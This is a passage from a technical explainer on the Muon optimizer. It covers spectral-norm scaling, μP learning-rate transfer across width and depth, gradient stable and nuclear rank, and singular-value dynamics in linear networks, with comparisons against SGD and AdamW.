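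Neural tangent parametrization comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks and has the opposite problem. Its output layer is also √n times too large, which makes the hidden layers' gradients too large by the same factor. But its hidden learning rate is n times smaller, so the hidden updates are √n times too small. As width grows, the spectral norm of these updates goes to zero and the features stop changing.

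Yang and colleagues checked this on three-layer networks of width 16 to 4,096, which they trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 images. Under μP, the relative change in the features over training stayed about the same across widths, as did the relative change in the weights, measured in spectral norm. Under neural tangent parametrization, both fell with width n, roughly as 1/√n. All the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, so a low training loss doesn't show that a network's features have changed.

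### Muon as steepest descent under the spectral norm

The condition fixes the size of a step, and with one further idea it also gives the direction. For a small step, the loss changes by about ⟨G, ΔW⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries of the gradient and the update. We look for the step that makes this as negative as possible subject to ‖ΔW‖₂ ≤ r. Writing the gradient as a sum of singular pairs gives

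⟨G, ΔW⟩ = σ₁u₁ᵀΔWv₁ + σ₂u₂ᵀΔWv₂ + …

where the σᵢ are now the gradient's singular values. Since uᵢ and vᵢ have length one and ΔW stretches nothing by more than r, each factor uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ is at least −r. The step ΔW = −rUVᵀ makes every one of them equal to −r, so no other step can do better. It lowers the linearized loss by r times the nuclear norm of the gradient. The limit applies only to the largest singular value of the step, so raising all the others to the same level costs nothing.

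With r = η√(fan-out/fan-in), this is Bernstein's version of Muon without momentum. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) derived the same direction by penalizing the squared spectral norm of the step instead of capping it, which makes the step's length proportional to the gradient's nuclear norm. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (2024) then combined this approach with μP by measuring each matrix in a rescaled spectral norm, √(fan-in/fan-out) ‖W‖₂. In that norm, the targets for weights and updates are of order one whatever the layer's shape.

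A different limit on the step gives a different optimizer:

| Quantity limited to r | Best step | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | −rG/‖G‖_F | SGD with a normalized gradient |
| Largest absolute entry | −r sign(G) | Sign descent, or Adam without running averages |
| Spectral norm | −rUVᵀ | Muon without momentum |

Which of these steps is best depends on the norm used to measure their size. Suppose the gradient is the worked matrix from the first section, with one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.03. Per unit of spectral norm, the orthogonalized step lowers the linearized loss by 31, and the SGD step lowers it by only 1.9. Per unit of Frobenius norm, the SGD step lowers it more, by 1.38 compared with 0.98. The case for Muon therefore depends on whether the spectral norm is the right measure of a step. The feature-learning argument supports using the spectral norm because it limits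 how far a step can move a layer's output. But that argument concerns growth with width, and it doesn't show that Muon will reduce the loss faster at any particular width.

Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026) attempt a more direct explanation in *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs*. They derive the largest learning rate at which one step still lowers the loss. For SGD it is 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature of the loss, and for Muon it is 2/λ times the average singular value of the gradient. In a small image classifier without batch normalization, Muon remained stable at learning rates that made SGD diverge within a few steps. However, this is partly because the learning rate sets the step size differently in the two optimizers. A learning rate of 0.01 gives a Muon step with a spectral norm of 0.01, but an SGD step with a spectral norm of 0.01 times the gradient's. If we convert both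 limits to the spectral norm of the step, Muon's is no higher than SGD's, because the average singular value can't exceed the largest.

### Learning-rate transfer across width

The main practical use of these rules is to avoid tuning large models. If the best learning rate stays the same as width grows, or changes in a known way, developers can find it on a small model and carry it over to a large one, which is called learning-rate transfer. This matters for Muon, whose learning rate required precise tuning in *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (2025).

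Whether Muon's learning rate should change with width depends on the factor s from the previous section. Gupta and colleagues find that the learning rate needs no adjustment with Bernstein's factor, because it already gives every update the target norm. The original factor differs from Bernstein's only in layers with fewer outputs than inputs, and only by a constant if the layer keeps its proportions. Moonshot's factor, 0.2√max(A, B), grows with the square root of width, so the learning rate has to shrink as 1/√n to compensate. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived this result in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*.

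AdamW's learning rate must fall faster than Muon's as width grows. For a single training example, the gradient has rank one, and so does its matrix of signs, which for the 1,024-to-4,096 layer has a spectral norm of √(1,024 × 4,096) = 2,048. Reducing this to 2 requires a learning rate of 1/1,024, or 1/fan-in, which is also μP's rule for Adam. According to this theory, Moonshot's reuse of AdamW's learning rate for Muon can be exactly right at only one width, because if a model becomes four times as wide, the learning rate should fall to a quarter for AdamW and to a half for Moonshot's Muon.

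Zheng and colleagues tested their rule on GPT-2-style models trained with Moonshot's Muon. As the models became wider, the best learning rate shifted substantially under standard parametrization but barely moved under their rule. Each run lasted only 300 million tokens, and the main tests used no weight decay, so the conditions differed from those of a full-scale training run. Gupta and colleagues also report learning-rate transfer across width for Muon, in models based on Llama 2.

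There is similar support for Scion, an optimizer that takes Muon's step in the hidden layers and uses other norms for the first and last layers. *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (2025) proved that the learning rate giving the largest stable feature change does not depend on hidden width. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to the version with weight decay.

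The strongest objection comes from a 2025 study of Adam, cited by Pot and colleagues, in which Kosson and colleagues found that μP's alignment assumption holds only briefly at the start of large training runs. For most of training, weight decay kept changes in the features similar across widths, and μP acted mainly as a learning-rate warmup. Muon is less exposed to this problem because orthogonalization fixes the norm of every update. In a widening layer, a full-rank orthogonalized update also stretches every input equally, so its effect doesn't depend on alignment. However, *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) notes that the usual implementation gives the weights themselves the right norm across widths but not necessarily throughout training.

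### Extending the rule to depth

Yang and colleagues assumed a fixed number of layers, and Zheng and colleagues extended the condition to models of increasing depth. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running hidden vector h, so a deeper model sums more contributions. Suppose each of L blocks adds αW₂W₁h to h. At initialization, the blocks' outputs point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only as √L, and a multiplier α of 1/√L would stop it from growing with depth. Training changes the blocks in a coordinated way, so the changes in their outputs add up in proportion to L. To keep the total change from growing with depth, each block can contribute a change of order 1/L at most.

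Apart from changes in h, one step alters a block's output by

α(W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁)h.

If α = 1/L and the matrices follow the width rule, all three terms have the right order. If α = 1/√L, the updates must be √L times smaller to keep the first two terms at 1/L, and the product ΔW₂ΔW₁ then contributes only L^(−3/2). Over 64 blocks, its total would be an eighth of each other term's, and this fraction falls with depth. A block with a single matrix has no such product, so theories built on single-matrix blocks could allow 1/√L. Transformer blocks contain several matrices, so Zheng and colleagues recommend 1/L, in agreement with CompleteP, an earlier depth rule for Adam.

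This is easy to apply with Muon. Multiplying a block's output by 1/L also shrinks its gradients, but orthogonalization discards the gradient's size, so the learning rate doesn't need to change. SGD would need a further correction. Pot and colleagues reached the same 1/L rule for Scion and observed learning-rate transfer across depth in a small GPT, a vision transformer and an MLP-only image network.

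Zheng and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models and found that the best learning rate drifted with depth under the 1/√L multiplier but held steady under 1/L, for both the original Muon and Moonshot's version. Standard parametrization also appeared to transfer well across depth with Moonshot's version, but this depended on the normalization layers, which rescale the hidden vectors. When they removed those layers, training under standard parametrization became unstable, while the 1/L rule still worked at 256 layers. A stable learning rate doesn't guarantee the lowest loss. With Sophia, another optimizer they tested, standard parametrization reached a lower loss in one comparison after they tuned each model separately.

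## Why the rule relies on gradients of low stable rank

The spectral scaling condition sets a target for an update's largest singular value, but the SGD learning rates derived from it also depend on the other singular values. With one training example, the gradient has only one nonzero singular value. Batches usually contain many examples, so the derivation by Yang and colleagues requires the gradient's stable rank to stay low as the network widens. Muon's updates have a high stable rank by design, so the derivation has to change for them.

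### Where the argument uses low stable rank

Suppose a gradient G has stable rank s, so that its squared Frobenius norm is s times its squared spectral norm. The SGD update ΔW = −ηG then has stable rank s too. It stretches a random input by a typical factor of

‖ΔW‖₂ √(s/fan-in).

With s = 1 and a fan-in of 1,024, this is 1/32 of the spectral norm. A low-rank update can therefore change the features by the required amount only if the incoming features lie close to its top input directions. For a single example, the features align exactly with the update's top input direction. A batch update averages one rank-one matrix per example, so it always contains a term aligned with each example's features.

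Low stable rank also makes it possible to use the Frobenius norm, which takes little compute, in place of the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is larger by a factor of √s. Yang and colleagues suggest dividing the gradient by its Frobenius norm and multiplying by the target √(fan-out/fan-in). If s = 10, the update's spectral norm is about a third of the target, but one tuned learning rate corrects this at every width as long as s doesn't change with width.

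The estimate of the gradient's size also assumes low stable rank. One SGD step changes the loss by about η‖G‖_F², which equals s‖ΔW‖₂‖G‖₂, where s is the stable rank of G. The derivation of the learning rate fan-out/fan-in dropped the factor s. Keeping it gives a learning rate of s · fan-out/fan-in, so if the stable rank grew in proportion to the width n, the original formula would be wrong by a factor of n.

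Some earlier optimizers had a related flaw. They kept the Frobenius norm of the update proportional to that of the weights, which would be reasonable if both had similarly shaped spectra. But random weights in an n × n layer have a stable rank proportional to n, so when the update has low rank, this rule makes its spectral norm √n times too large.

### Evidence from small networks and language models

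Yang and colleagues tested the low-rank claim on networks with three weight layers, two hidden layers of width 300 and either ReLU or tanh activations. They passed random batches of CIFAR-10 images through each network and computed one gradient step for the middle matrix. The step's stable rank stayed below 10 even for large batches, out of a possible 300. The alignment between the update and the incoming features also fell little as the batch grew, and the results looked similar after training. The gradient is the product of two matrices, one containing the batch's features and the other the error signals coming back from the output, and both also had low stable rank.

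This test was fairly easy to pass because the network had only ten outputs. If the network had been linear, no hidden-layer gradient could have had a rank above 10. The activation functions remove that strict limit, but a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens would be a harder case. The test also used a single width, so it couldn't show whether stable rank grows with width. Yang and colleagues instead rely on a proof that the ratio of an update's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm stays bounded as width goes to infinity. The proof covers SGD, Adam and other optimizers that process the gradient entry by entry, but not Muon.

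The full argument assumes a fixed batch size. It also assumes that updates don't almost perfectly cancel against the existing weights and features, and that the contributions of different examples in a batch don't almost perfectly cancel one another. Yang and colleagues checked for cancellation in networks of different widths and found no sign that it worsened as width grew. An example's own gradient supplied about 1/√B of the total change in its features, where B is the batch size, or about 7% for their batch of 200 images. This share doesn't depend on width, but it would shrink if the batch grew with the model.

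Momentum matrices from language models give indirect evidence that gradients have low stable rank. In the models that Magakyan and colleagues trained, each momentum matrix has one outlying singular value. At their largest width, 2,560, if the outlier were ten times as large as the second-largest singular value, the stable rank would be at most 27.

These models were trained with Muon, which could itself have changed the gradients. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) compares the effective rank of gradients under Muon and AdamW. In four-layer networks trained with ordinary backpropagation, the effective rank was only 5–16% higher under Muon, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The increase was 28–154% under feedback alignment, a method that sends errors backward through fixed random matrices. In ordinary training, Muon therefore flattens the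 update but seems to change the gradient's spectrum little.

### What changes when the update has full stable rank

Exact orthogonalization turns a full-rank n × n gradient into an update with stable rank n, the highest possible. The table compares three n × n matrices with spectral norm 1.

| Matrix | Stable rank | Frobenius norm | Typical entry | Typical entry at n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
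| Rank-one update | 1 | 1 | 1/n | 0.001 |
| Orthogonalized update | n | √n | 1/√n | 0.031 |
| Random Gaussian weights | n/4 | √n/2 | 1/(2√n) | 0.016 |

Both updates meet the spectral target, but the entries of the orthogonalized update are √n times larger than those of the rank-one update. At n = 1,024, if a step has 1% of the spectral norm of the random weights, a rank-one step changes a typical weight by about 0.06% and an orthogonalized step changes it by 2%. So the idea that individual weights barely move in very wide networks doesn't apply to Muon. The old rule of matching Frobenius norms fails for SGD but has the right scaling for Muon, because the weights and Muon's update both have stable rank proportional to n.

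Alignment also matters much less, because a full-rank orthogonalized update stretches every input by its full spectral norm unless the layer has fewer outputs than inputs. With 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the update maps 3,072 input dimensions to zero and stretches a random input half as much as a perfectly aligned one. That fraction doesn't change with width if the ratio of inputs to outputs stays fixed.

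Orthogonalization also discards the gradient's size, so Muon with Bernstein's factor satisfies the norm condition for updates whether or not the gradient has low stable rank. The update is not guaranteed to be useful, though, because it is just as large along directions where the gradient was tiny and possibly mostly noise.

Muon's update can reach full stable rank only if the batch is large enough. A gradient computed from B tokens has rank at most B, so Muon's first step on a single token would have rank one, like SGD's. Language-model batches contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than the width of any layer. In practice the stable rank still falls somewhat short of the maximum because five Newton–Schulz steps leave the smallest singular values below 1.

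A high stable rank causes trouble when an optimizer fixes a norm of the update other than the spectral norm. Two n × n updates with equal Frobenius norms but stable ranks of 1 and n differ by a factor of √n in spectral norm. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Muon, Shampoo and SOAP in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They found that the best learning rate for some matrix-based optimizers still drifted with width under μP, particularly when the optimizer fixed the root-mean-square entry of the update. Fixing the update's spectral norm reduced the drift. They also reject Moonshot's practice of matching the size of Muon's update entries to AdamW's as a way to scale the learning rate with width.

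### When a spectral step beats a gradient step

A correct step size still leaves open why equal singular values should reduce the loss faster. Davis and Drusvyatskiy compare one step of gradient descent with one step of spectral gradient descent, which orthogonalizes the gradient exactly and uses no momentum. Their simplest case is a single layer W with a squared loss. The columns of A are the layer's inputs for N examples, and the columns of Y are the desired outputs:

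L(W) = ‖WA − Y‖_F² / (2N).

Since this loss is quadratic, we can write the effect of any step exactly:

L(W + ΔW) = L(W) + ⟨G, ΔW⟩ + ‖ΔW A‖_F² / (2N).

The middle term is the gain that the gradient promises, and the last is the penalty for overshooting. The penalty depends on the data, but we can bound it in two ways that separate the step from the data:

‖ΔW A‖_F ≤ ‖A‖₂ ‖ΔW‖_F

‖ΔW A‖_F ≤ ‖A‖_F ‖ΔW‖₂

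Minimizing the loss under the first bound gives gradient descent, and under the second it gives the orthogonalized step.

| Method | Step | Guaranteed fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −(N/‖A‖₂²) G | N‖G‖_F² / (2‖A‖₂²) |
| Spectral gradient descent | −(N‖G‖_*/‖A‖_F²) UVᵀ | N‖G‖_*² / (2‖A‖_F²) |

Dividing the second guarantee by the first gives

(‖G‖_*²/‖G‖_F²) / (‖A‖_F²/‖A‖₂²),

which is the nuclear rank of the gradient divided by the stable rank of the incoming activations. The spectral step has the better guarantee when this ratio exceeds 1. A better guarantee doesn't ensure a better result, but in this quadratic case gradient descent can achieve at most twice its guarantee with the step shown. If the ratio is at least 2, the spectral step therefore lowers the loss at least as much.

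The criterion makes sense given what limits gradient descent. When the activations have low stable rank, most of their energy lies along one input direction. A learning rate small enough not to overshoot in that direction is much too small for the others. An orthogonalized step doesn't favour that direction, so it can make more progress along the others. This helps only if moving along many of them would reduce the loss, as a high nuclear rank of the gradient indicates.

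Low stable rank is common in activations because many activation functions have a nonzero average output. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so all its output vectors share a component along their mean. For Gaussian inputs, the average squared length of these vectors is π times the squared length of their mean. With enough examples, this keeps the stable rank close to π or below, however wide the layer.

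Davis and Drusvyatskiy extended the comparison to networks that train all their layers at once, including transformers. The curvature of the loss then has an additional term that doesn't depend on the activations, but passing the same test, applied to each layer, is still enough to give the spectral step the better guarantee. The result leaves out the higher-order terms in the loss, so it holds only for small enough steps.

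### NanoGPT measurements and a counterexample

Davis and Drusvyatskiy tested whether real training meets the criterion by tracking both ranks in a NanoGPT model trained with Muon. In every block, the activations inside the MLPs had a stable rank far below the maximum of 3,072. The normalized vectors entering the attention and MLP layers also had low stable rank. The gradients of the MLP matrices kept a high nuclear rank throughout the run. The nuclear rank was usually high for the gradients of the query, key and output matrices too, but more modest for those of the value matrices.

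The margin was smaller for the embedding and output layers. The input to the embedding matrix is a set of one-hot vectors, and its stable rank is exactly one divided by the frequency of the most common token. Here it was about 26, so this token made up nearly 4% of the text. The nuclear rank of the embedding gradient rose from roughly 100 to 400, so its ratio to the stable rank went from about 4 to 15. Using Muon for the embeddings changed the loss curves only slightly. For the output layer, the gradient's nuclear rank averaged 42.7 over the last 1,000 steps. These results are consistent with the practice of training both layers with AdamW, but they don't justify it, because the spectral step is still the better choice for both under the criterion.

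The criterion is not always met. Davis and Drusvyatskiy trained a 100 × 100 matrix on random ReLU features, and spectral descent easily beat gradient descent. They then replaced ReLU with SwiGLU, which multiplies two transformed copies of the input. SwiGLU's average output is close to zero at random initialization, so the activations no longer share a dominant direction and their stable rank grows with width. The stable rank exceeded the gradient's nuclear rank, and gradient descent became much faster than spectral descent. In a deeper SwiGLU network, spectral descent had an early lead with 512 examples. Using about 8,200 examples raised the activations' stable rank, and the lead disappeared.

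Gated activations like SwiGLU are common in language models, so this exception could matter in practice. Wang and colleagues had trained 160-million-parameter models with ordinary and gated MLPs, and Davis and Drusvyatskiy reanalysed their losses after 10,000 steps:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Ordinary MLP | Gated MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None (Adam throughout) | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| MLP output matrix only | 3.702 | 3.784 |
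| All attention and MLP matrices | 3.565 | 3.513 |

Switching only the MLP output matrix to Muon gave 62% of the full improvement with an ordinary MLP but 27% with a gated one. This matrix receives the gated activations, so the criterion predicts the drop. But the total improvement was slightly larger in the gated model, so gating seems to have changed which matrices benefit from Muon without reducing the overall benefit.

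### How low stable rank and high nuclear rank fit together

A gradient can have both the few dominant directions that the SGD scaling rule requires and the many useful ones that the spectral step requires. The worked matrix from the first section is an example. Its stable rank is only 1.9, so its Frobenius norm is a fair substitute for its spectral norm, yet its nuclear rank is 505. If it were the gradient of a layer whose activations had a stable rank of 5, the spectral step's guarantee would be about 100 times better. Stable rank limits nuclear rank only from below, so a matrix with a low stable rank can still have a high nuclear rank.

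Real momentum matrices appear to have this shape. Magakyan and colleagues found that the bulk of the singular values is roughly exponential. If it were exactly exponential, a matrix with 2,560 singular values and an outlier ten times as large as the next value would have a stable rank of about 2 and a nuclear rank of roughly 600.

A conflict remains over batch size. A gradient's nuclear rank can't exceed its ordinary rank, which can't exceed the number of tokens in the batch. If the batch stays fixed while width grows, as Yang and colleagues assume, the nuclear rank eventually stops growing. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that the spectral advantage can grow in proportion to width, which is possible only if the amount of data per step grows too. In their model, gradient descent first removes the error along the dominant direction, leaving a gradient spread over many directions. Its stable rank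 and nuclear rank then both rise, so the SGD scaling argument would no longer apply. The spectra of Magakyan and colleagues suggest that language models don't reach this state, since the outlier persists after the initial period.

### What a one-step comparison leaves out

Both steps in the derivation use step sizes that depend on the current activations, and the spectral step is also proportional to the gradient's nuclear norm. Muon's step size instead follows the learning-rate schedule, and its momentum combines gradients from many earlier points. The criterion also treats every small singular value of the gradient as a possible gain, even if it comes from sampling noise.

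A long run is more complicated because each optimizer soon reaches different weights with different gradients. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that the nuclear rank stays high for a substantial part of training, but only along the path of gradient descent. Their result describes the gain from switching to a spectral step at some point on that path, not from a whole run of spectral steps. They also cite Shen and colleagues (2025), who derived a similar condition from the curvature of the loss and found that it held in a small network during the early and middle phases of training, which leaves the late phase uncertain.

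The most important omission is Adam, because developers weigh Muon against AdamW, not plain gradient descent. Adam already rescales the gradient in its own way, so Davis and Drusvyatskiy call their comparison a geometric heuristic. The measured gains over AdamW are far smaller than the hundredfold advantage in the worked example. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon was about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW in models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled Muon's learning rate by the spectral rule and its weight decay as one over width. Under standard parametrization, the advantage shrank quickly as the models grew.

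AdamW outperforms Muon in some settings. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW in a small NanoGPT trained on Shakespeare, but AdamW did better in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with the architecture and training budget matched. The experiments were small, with three runs per optimizer, but they show that Muon's advantage over AdamW depends on the task as well as on the use of matrix-shaped weights.

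## Singular value growth in linear networks under gradient descent and Muon

Comparing single steps can't show what a long run does to the weights. Theorists can follow a whole run exactly in a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input x by two weight matrices in turn:

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

A single matrix could compute the same function, but training two together makes learning nonlinear, as it is in deeper networks. Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. Under a squared loss, all that the network can learn is then in one matrix, the correlation between outputs and inputs:

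C = s₁q₁r₁ᵀ + s₂q₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each singular pair is a component to learn, in which an input direction r predicts an output direction q with strength s. The loss is lowest when W₂W₁ equals C, so each s is the target for one singular value of W₂W₁.

### Gradient descent: strong components first

Assume that both layers start very small and that their singular directions already line up with those of C. Each component then develops independently of the others. Let a be its singular value in each layer, so that σ = a² is its singular value in the product. The gradient's singular value for that component is a(s − a²), and with very small steps we get

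da/dt = a(s − a²)

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

Here t is the learning rate times the number of steps, and σ₀ is the starting value. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived this S-shaped curve in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). The singular value first grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, so the time needed to learn a component is roughly proportional to 1/s.

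The factor a in the gradient delays the weak components, because a component's gradient is tiny while a is tiny. Once the strong components have been learned, almost no gradient remains, and the loss stays on a plateau until the next component has grown large enough to lower it noticeably. During the plateau, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

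### Spectral gradient descent: all components together

Orthogonalization replaces the gradient's singular value a(s − a²) with 1, however small it was. Starting from near zero, the equations become

da/dt = 1 until a reaches √s, and 0 afterwards

σ(t) = min(t², s).

Under Muon, all components grow at the same rate, and each stops when it reaches its target. The time this takes is proportional to √s, so the weakest component stops first and the strongest last. There are no plateaus because the speed doesn't depend on a. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) derived this behaviour in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, and Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) proved a version of it as a theorem in *To Use or not to Use Muon*.

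The theorem assumes a squared loss, whitened inputs, full-batch gradients, exact orthogonalization without momentum, and infinitely small steps and starting weights. It also assumes the singular directions line up from the start. This last assumption is reasonable for gradient descent because small weights turn toward the directions in the data early in training.

Muon's alignment can be slower. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) studied it in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. In matrix factorization, two matrices are trained so that their product matches a target matrix, which is the same problem as the linear network with whitened inputs. When the target has two components but the model can fit only one, the misalignment shrinks as t^(−2(1 − 1/r)), where r is the ratio of the two strengths. Muon is therefore slow to separate components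 of similar strength. The exponent is −1.8 if one component is ten times as strong as the other, but only −0.18 if it is 10% stronger.

### Two components with targets of 10 and 1

Suppose every singular value in each layer starts at 0.001, and the run ends when both components have reached 99% of their targets.

| | Gradient descent | Spectral gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the component with target 10 | 1.04 | 3.15 |
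| Time to learn the component with target 1 | 9.2 | 0.99 |
| Singular values of the product, halfway through | 10 and 0.01 | 2.5 and 1 |
| Singular values of each layer, halfway through | 3.2 and 0.1 | 1.6 and 1 |
| Singular values of the product, at convergence | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Singular values of each layer, at convergence | 3.2 and 1 | 3.2 and 1 |

The times in the two columns aren't comparable, because the same learning rate produces steps of different sizes under the two methods. Gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the weak component as the strong one, while spectral gradient descent takes three times as long to learn the strong component as the weak one. Halfway through, the product's singular values differ by a factor of about 1,000 under gradient descent and 2.5 under spectral gradient descent.

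At time 1, the weights under spectral gradient descent have equal singular values. The spectrum then becomes uneven, because the weak component has reached its final value and only the strong one still has a gradient. For the last two-thirds of the run, the update has just one nonzero singular value. Both optimizers end with singular values of 10 and 1 because the data determine these values.

However, the data determine only the product of the two layers. Doubling W₂ and halving W₁ would leave the product unchanged, so the two optimizers could in principle end with different layers. Rhee and colleagues found that both approach the same balanced solution as the starting weights shrink, with the two layers having equal singular values for each component. Gradient descent preserves the difference between the squares of the two layers' singular values, while Muon preserves the difference between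 the singular values themselves, but only after the layers have aligned.

The data can also make the final singular values nearly equal. If the inputs aren't whitened, a component's target is its strength divided by the variance of the inputs along its direction. Vasudeva and colleagues give an example with three classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. The strengths differ by a factor of 2.5, but the targets are 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62, because the inputs also vary more along the directions of common classes. Gradient descent and spectral gradient descent both reach these values.

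Depth makes the singular values within each layer more even. In a linear network with L layers, each layer's singular value only has to reach the L-th root of the target singular value. With targets of 10 and 1, spectral gradient descent takes 10 times as long to learn the strong component as the weak one with a single layer, 3.2 times as long with two layers and 1.8 times as long with four. The final singular values of the two components in each layer have the same ratios.

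### Simplicity bias and tasks with several solutions

Gradient descent learns a low-rank function first and raises the rank only as needed to fit the data. This is a form of simplicity bias, a tendency to find simple solutions before complicated ones. The bias can determine which function the network ends up learning, but only if more than one function fits the data.

Dragutinović and colleagues showed this with a linear network that had seven input sources and seven output destinations, all connected through one shared 64 × 64 matrix. The task was always to map four numbers to four fixed vectors, but each source encoded the numbers differently. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted those pairs perfectly, but only SGD was also correct on the other 35. The shared matrix had a rank of about 4, the dimension of the task, under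 SGD and a much higher effective rank under spectral gradient descent. A solution shared by all the pairs gets a larger gradient than one specific to a single pair, so it grows first under SGD. Orthogonalization removes this difference in gradient size, so the shared solution no longer grows first.

They found a similar difference in a small transformer trained on sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed steps. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model could also continue sequences with a step of −2 when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon. But SGD failed too when they switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization or added MLPs, all of which are standard in language models. Adam and AdamW failed even in the original setting. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that replacing AdamW with Muon would make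 a language model generalize worse.

### A digit and a pixel that both predict the label

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested whether the linear theory describes feature learning in a nonlinear network trained with the full Muon optimizer. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST images of handwritten digits, each with one added bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. Either the handwritten shape or the pixel was enough to classify the training images. To find out which the network relied on, they made test images in which the two indicated different digits, such as a handwritten 7 with the pixel for a 6.

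After ten epochs, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, and the Muon network did the opposite. The SGD result also held in a run of 100 epochs. Both networks still represented both features, since linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the last hidden layer) could recover either one perfectly. The optimizer changed how much the output depended on each feature. An interpretability method that only checks whether a feature is present would miss this difference.

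The linear theory suggests an explanation. If the digit acts as the stronger component, SGD learns it first and can classify most images before the pixel matters, while Muon learns both at once. The theory also predicts that a brighter pixel should reverse the ranking, because the pixel would then become the stronger component. Dragutinović and colleagues varied the brightness and found that SGD was more accurate on the digit alone when the pixel was faint, and Muon was more accurate when it was bright. They found a similar crossover when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. The match with the theory is qualitative, since they inferred each feature's strength from accuracies and did not measure singular values.

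This explains the opposite result Vasudeva and colleagues reported. They coloured MNIST digits so that the colour matched the label in 99% of training images, and Muon learned to classify the exceptions sooner than a normalized form of SGD with momentum did. Colour was the dominant component of those images, so learning the strongest component first was a disadvantage. In another test, they stacked a digit correlated with the label on top of a photograph that determined the label. Muon again did better than SGD on the hardest group of images, but Adam eventually caught up with Muon.

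### Tuned comparisons on matrix factorization

If Muon is fast because of equal growth, it should help most when the target singular values are very uneven. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified Muon. The number of steps it needs to factorize a matrix doesn't depend on the condition number, the ratio of the largest target singular value to the smallest. For gradient descent and sign descent, the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the condition number.

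In *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026) tested the practical version of Muon, with momentum and five Newton–Schulz steps. They fitted 100 × 100 matrices of rank 15 for up to 3,000 steps and chose the best of 25 learning rates for each optimizer. The table gives some of the final losses.

| Condition number | Muon | AdamW | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
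| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 25 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 625 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |

Uneven targets do hurt Muon least. From the top row to the bottom, its loss rises by a factor of about 4,000, compared with about a million for AdamW and nearly a trillion for gradient descent. But AdamW reaches a lower loss than Muon in every row. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because losses this small mostly reflect how precisely an optimizer settles at the solution, not how quickly it gets close.

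Muon did better on some other tasks. When the factors had to be nonnegative, it clearly beat AdamW in five of six settings and tied in the sixth. The two also tied on a smoother nonnegative target. AdamW was best for short chains of nonnegative factors, but with six factors Muon's error was 10 to 100 times lower than the other optimizers'. Adding noise to the target removed this advantage.

In the study's most relevant test for interpretability, Parviz and colleagues fitted a symmetric matrix and compared the singular directions of the product with the target's true eigenvectors every 500 steps. AdamW recovered the eigenvectors steadily and in the right order. Under Muon, the match was close to random for about 1,500 steps and then improved abruptly, but it stayed less clean than AdamW's. Equal growth would explain this, because components with equal singular values have no unique singular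 directions. The individual directions become identifiable only when the components reach different targets.

### Overshooting near the solution

The exact equations assume infinitely small steps. With finite steps, Muon can keep overshooting a singular value's target. Suppose a layer's singular value is 0.01 below a target of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Spectral gradient descent moves it by 0.1, to 0.09 above the target. The next step takes it back to 0.01 below, and this repeats indefinitely. Gradient descent with the same learning rate shrinks the distance by about a fifth at each step. Rhee and colleagues showed that Muon converges if the learning rate halves at every step near the solution. Without such decay, components whose target is zero would also keep small singular values, of about the size of the learning rate.

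In *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) analysed this behaviour by picturing the loss as a "river valley", in which a gently sloping river runs between steep walls toward the solution. Their model is a matrix-fitting problem with one useful group of directions and two groups that should shrink to zero. With infinitely small steps, Muon brings those two groups to zero in a finite time, while gradient descent shrinks them only in proportion to 1/t.

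With a fixed learning rate η, Muon comes within a distance of order η of the solution in about 1/η steps. The bound on the number of steps for gradient descent is larger by a factor of log(1/η). Gradient descent can then keep improving, but Muon's next step raises the loss. Shen and colleagues extended the argument to Muon with momentum and found that the largest safe step shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. They also proved that Adam's step doesn't need to shrink this way.

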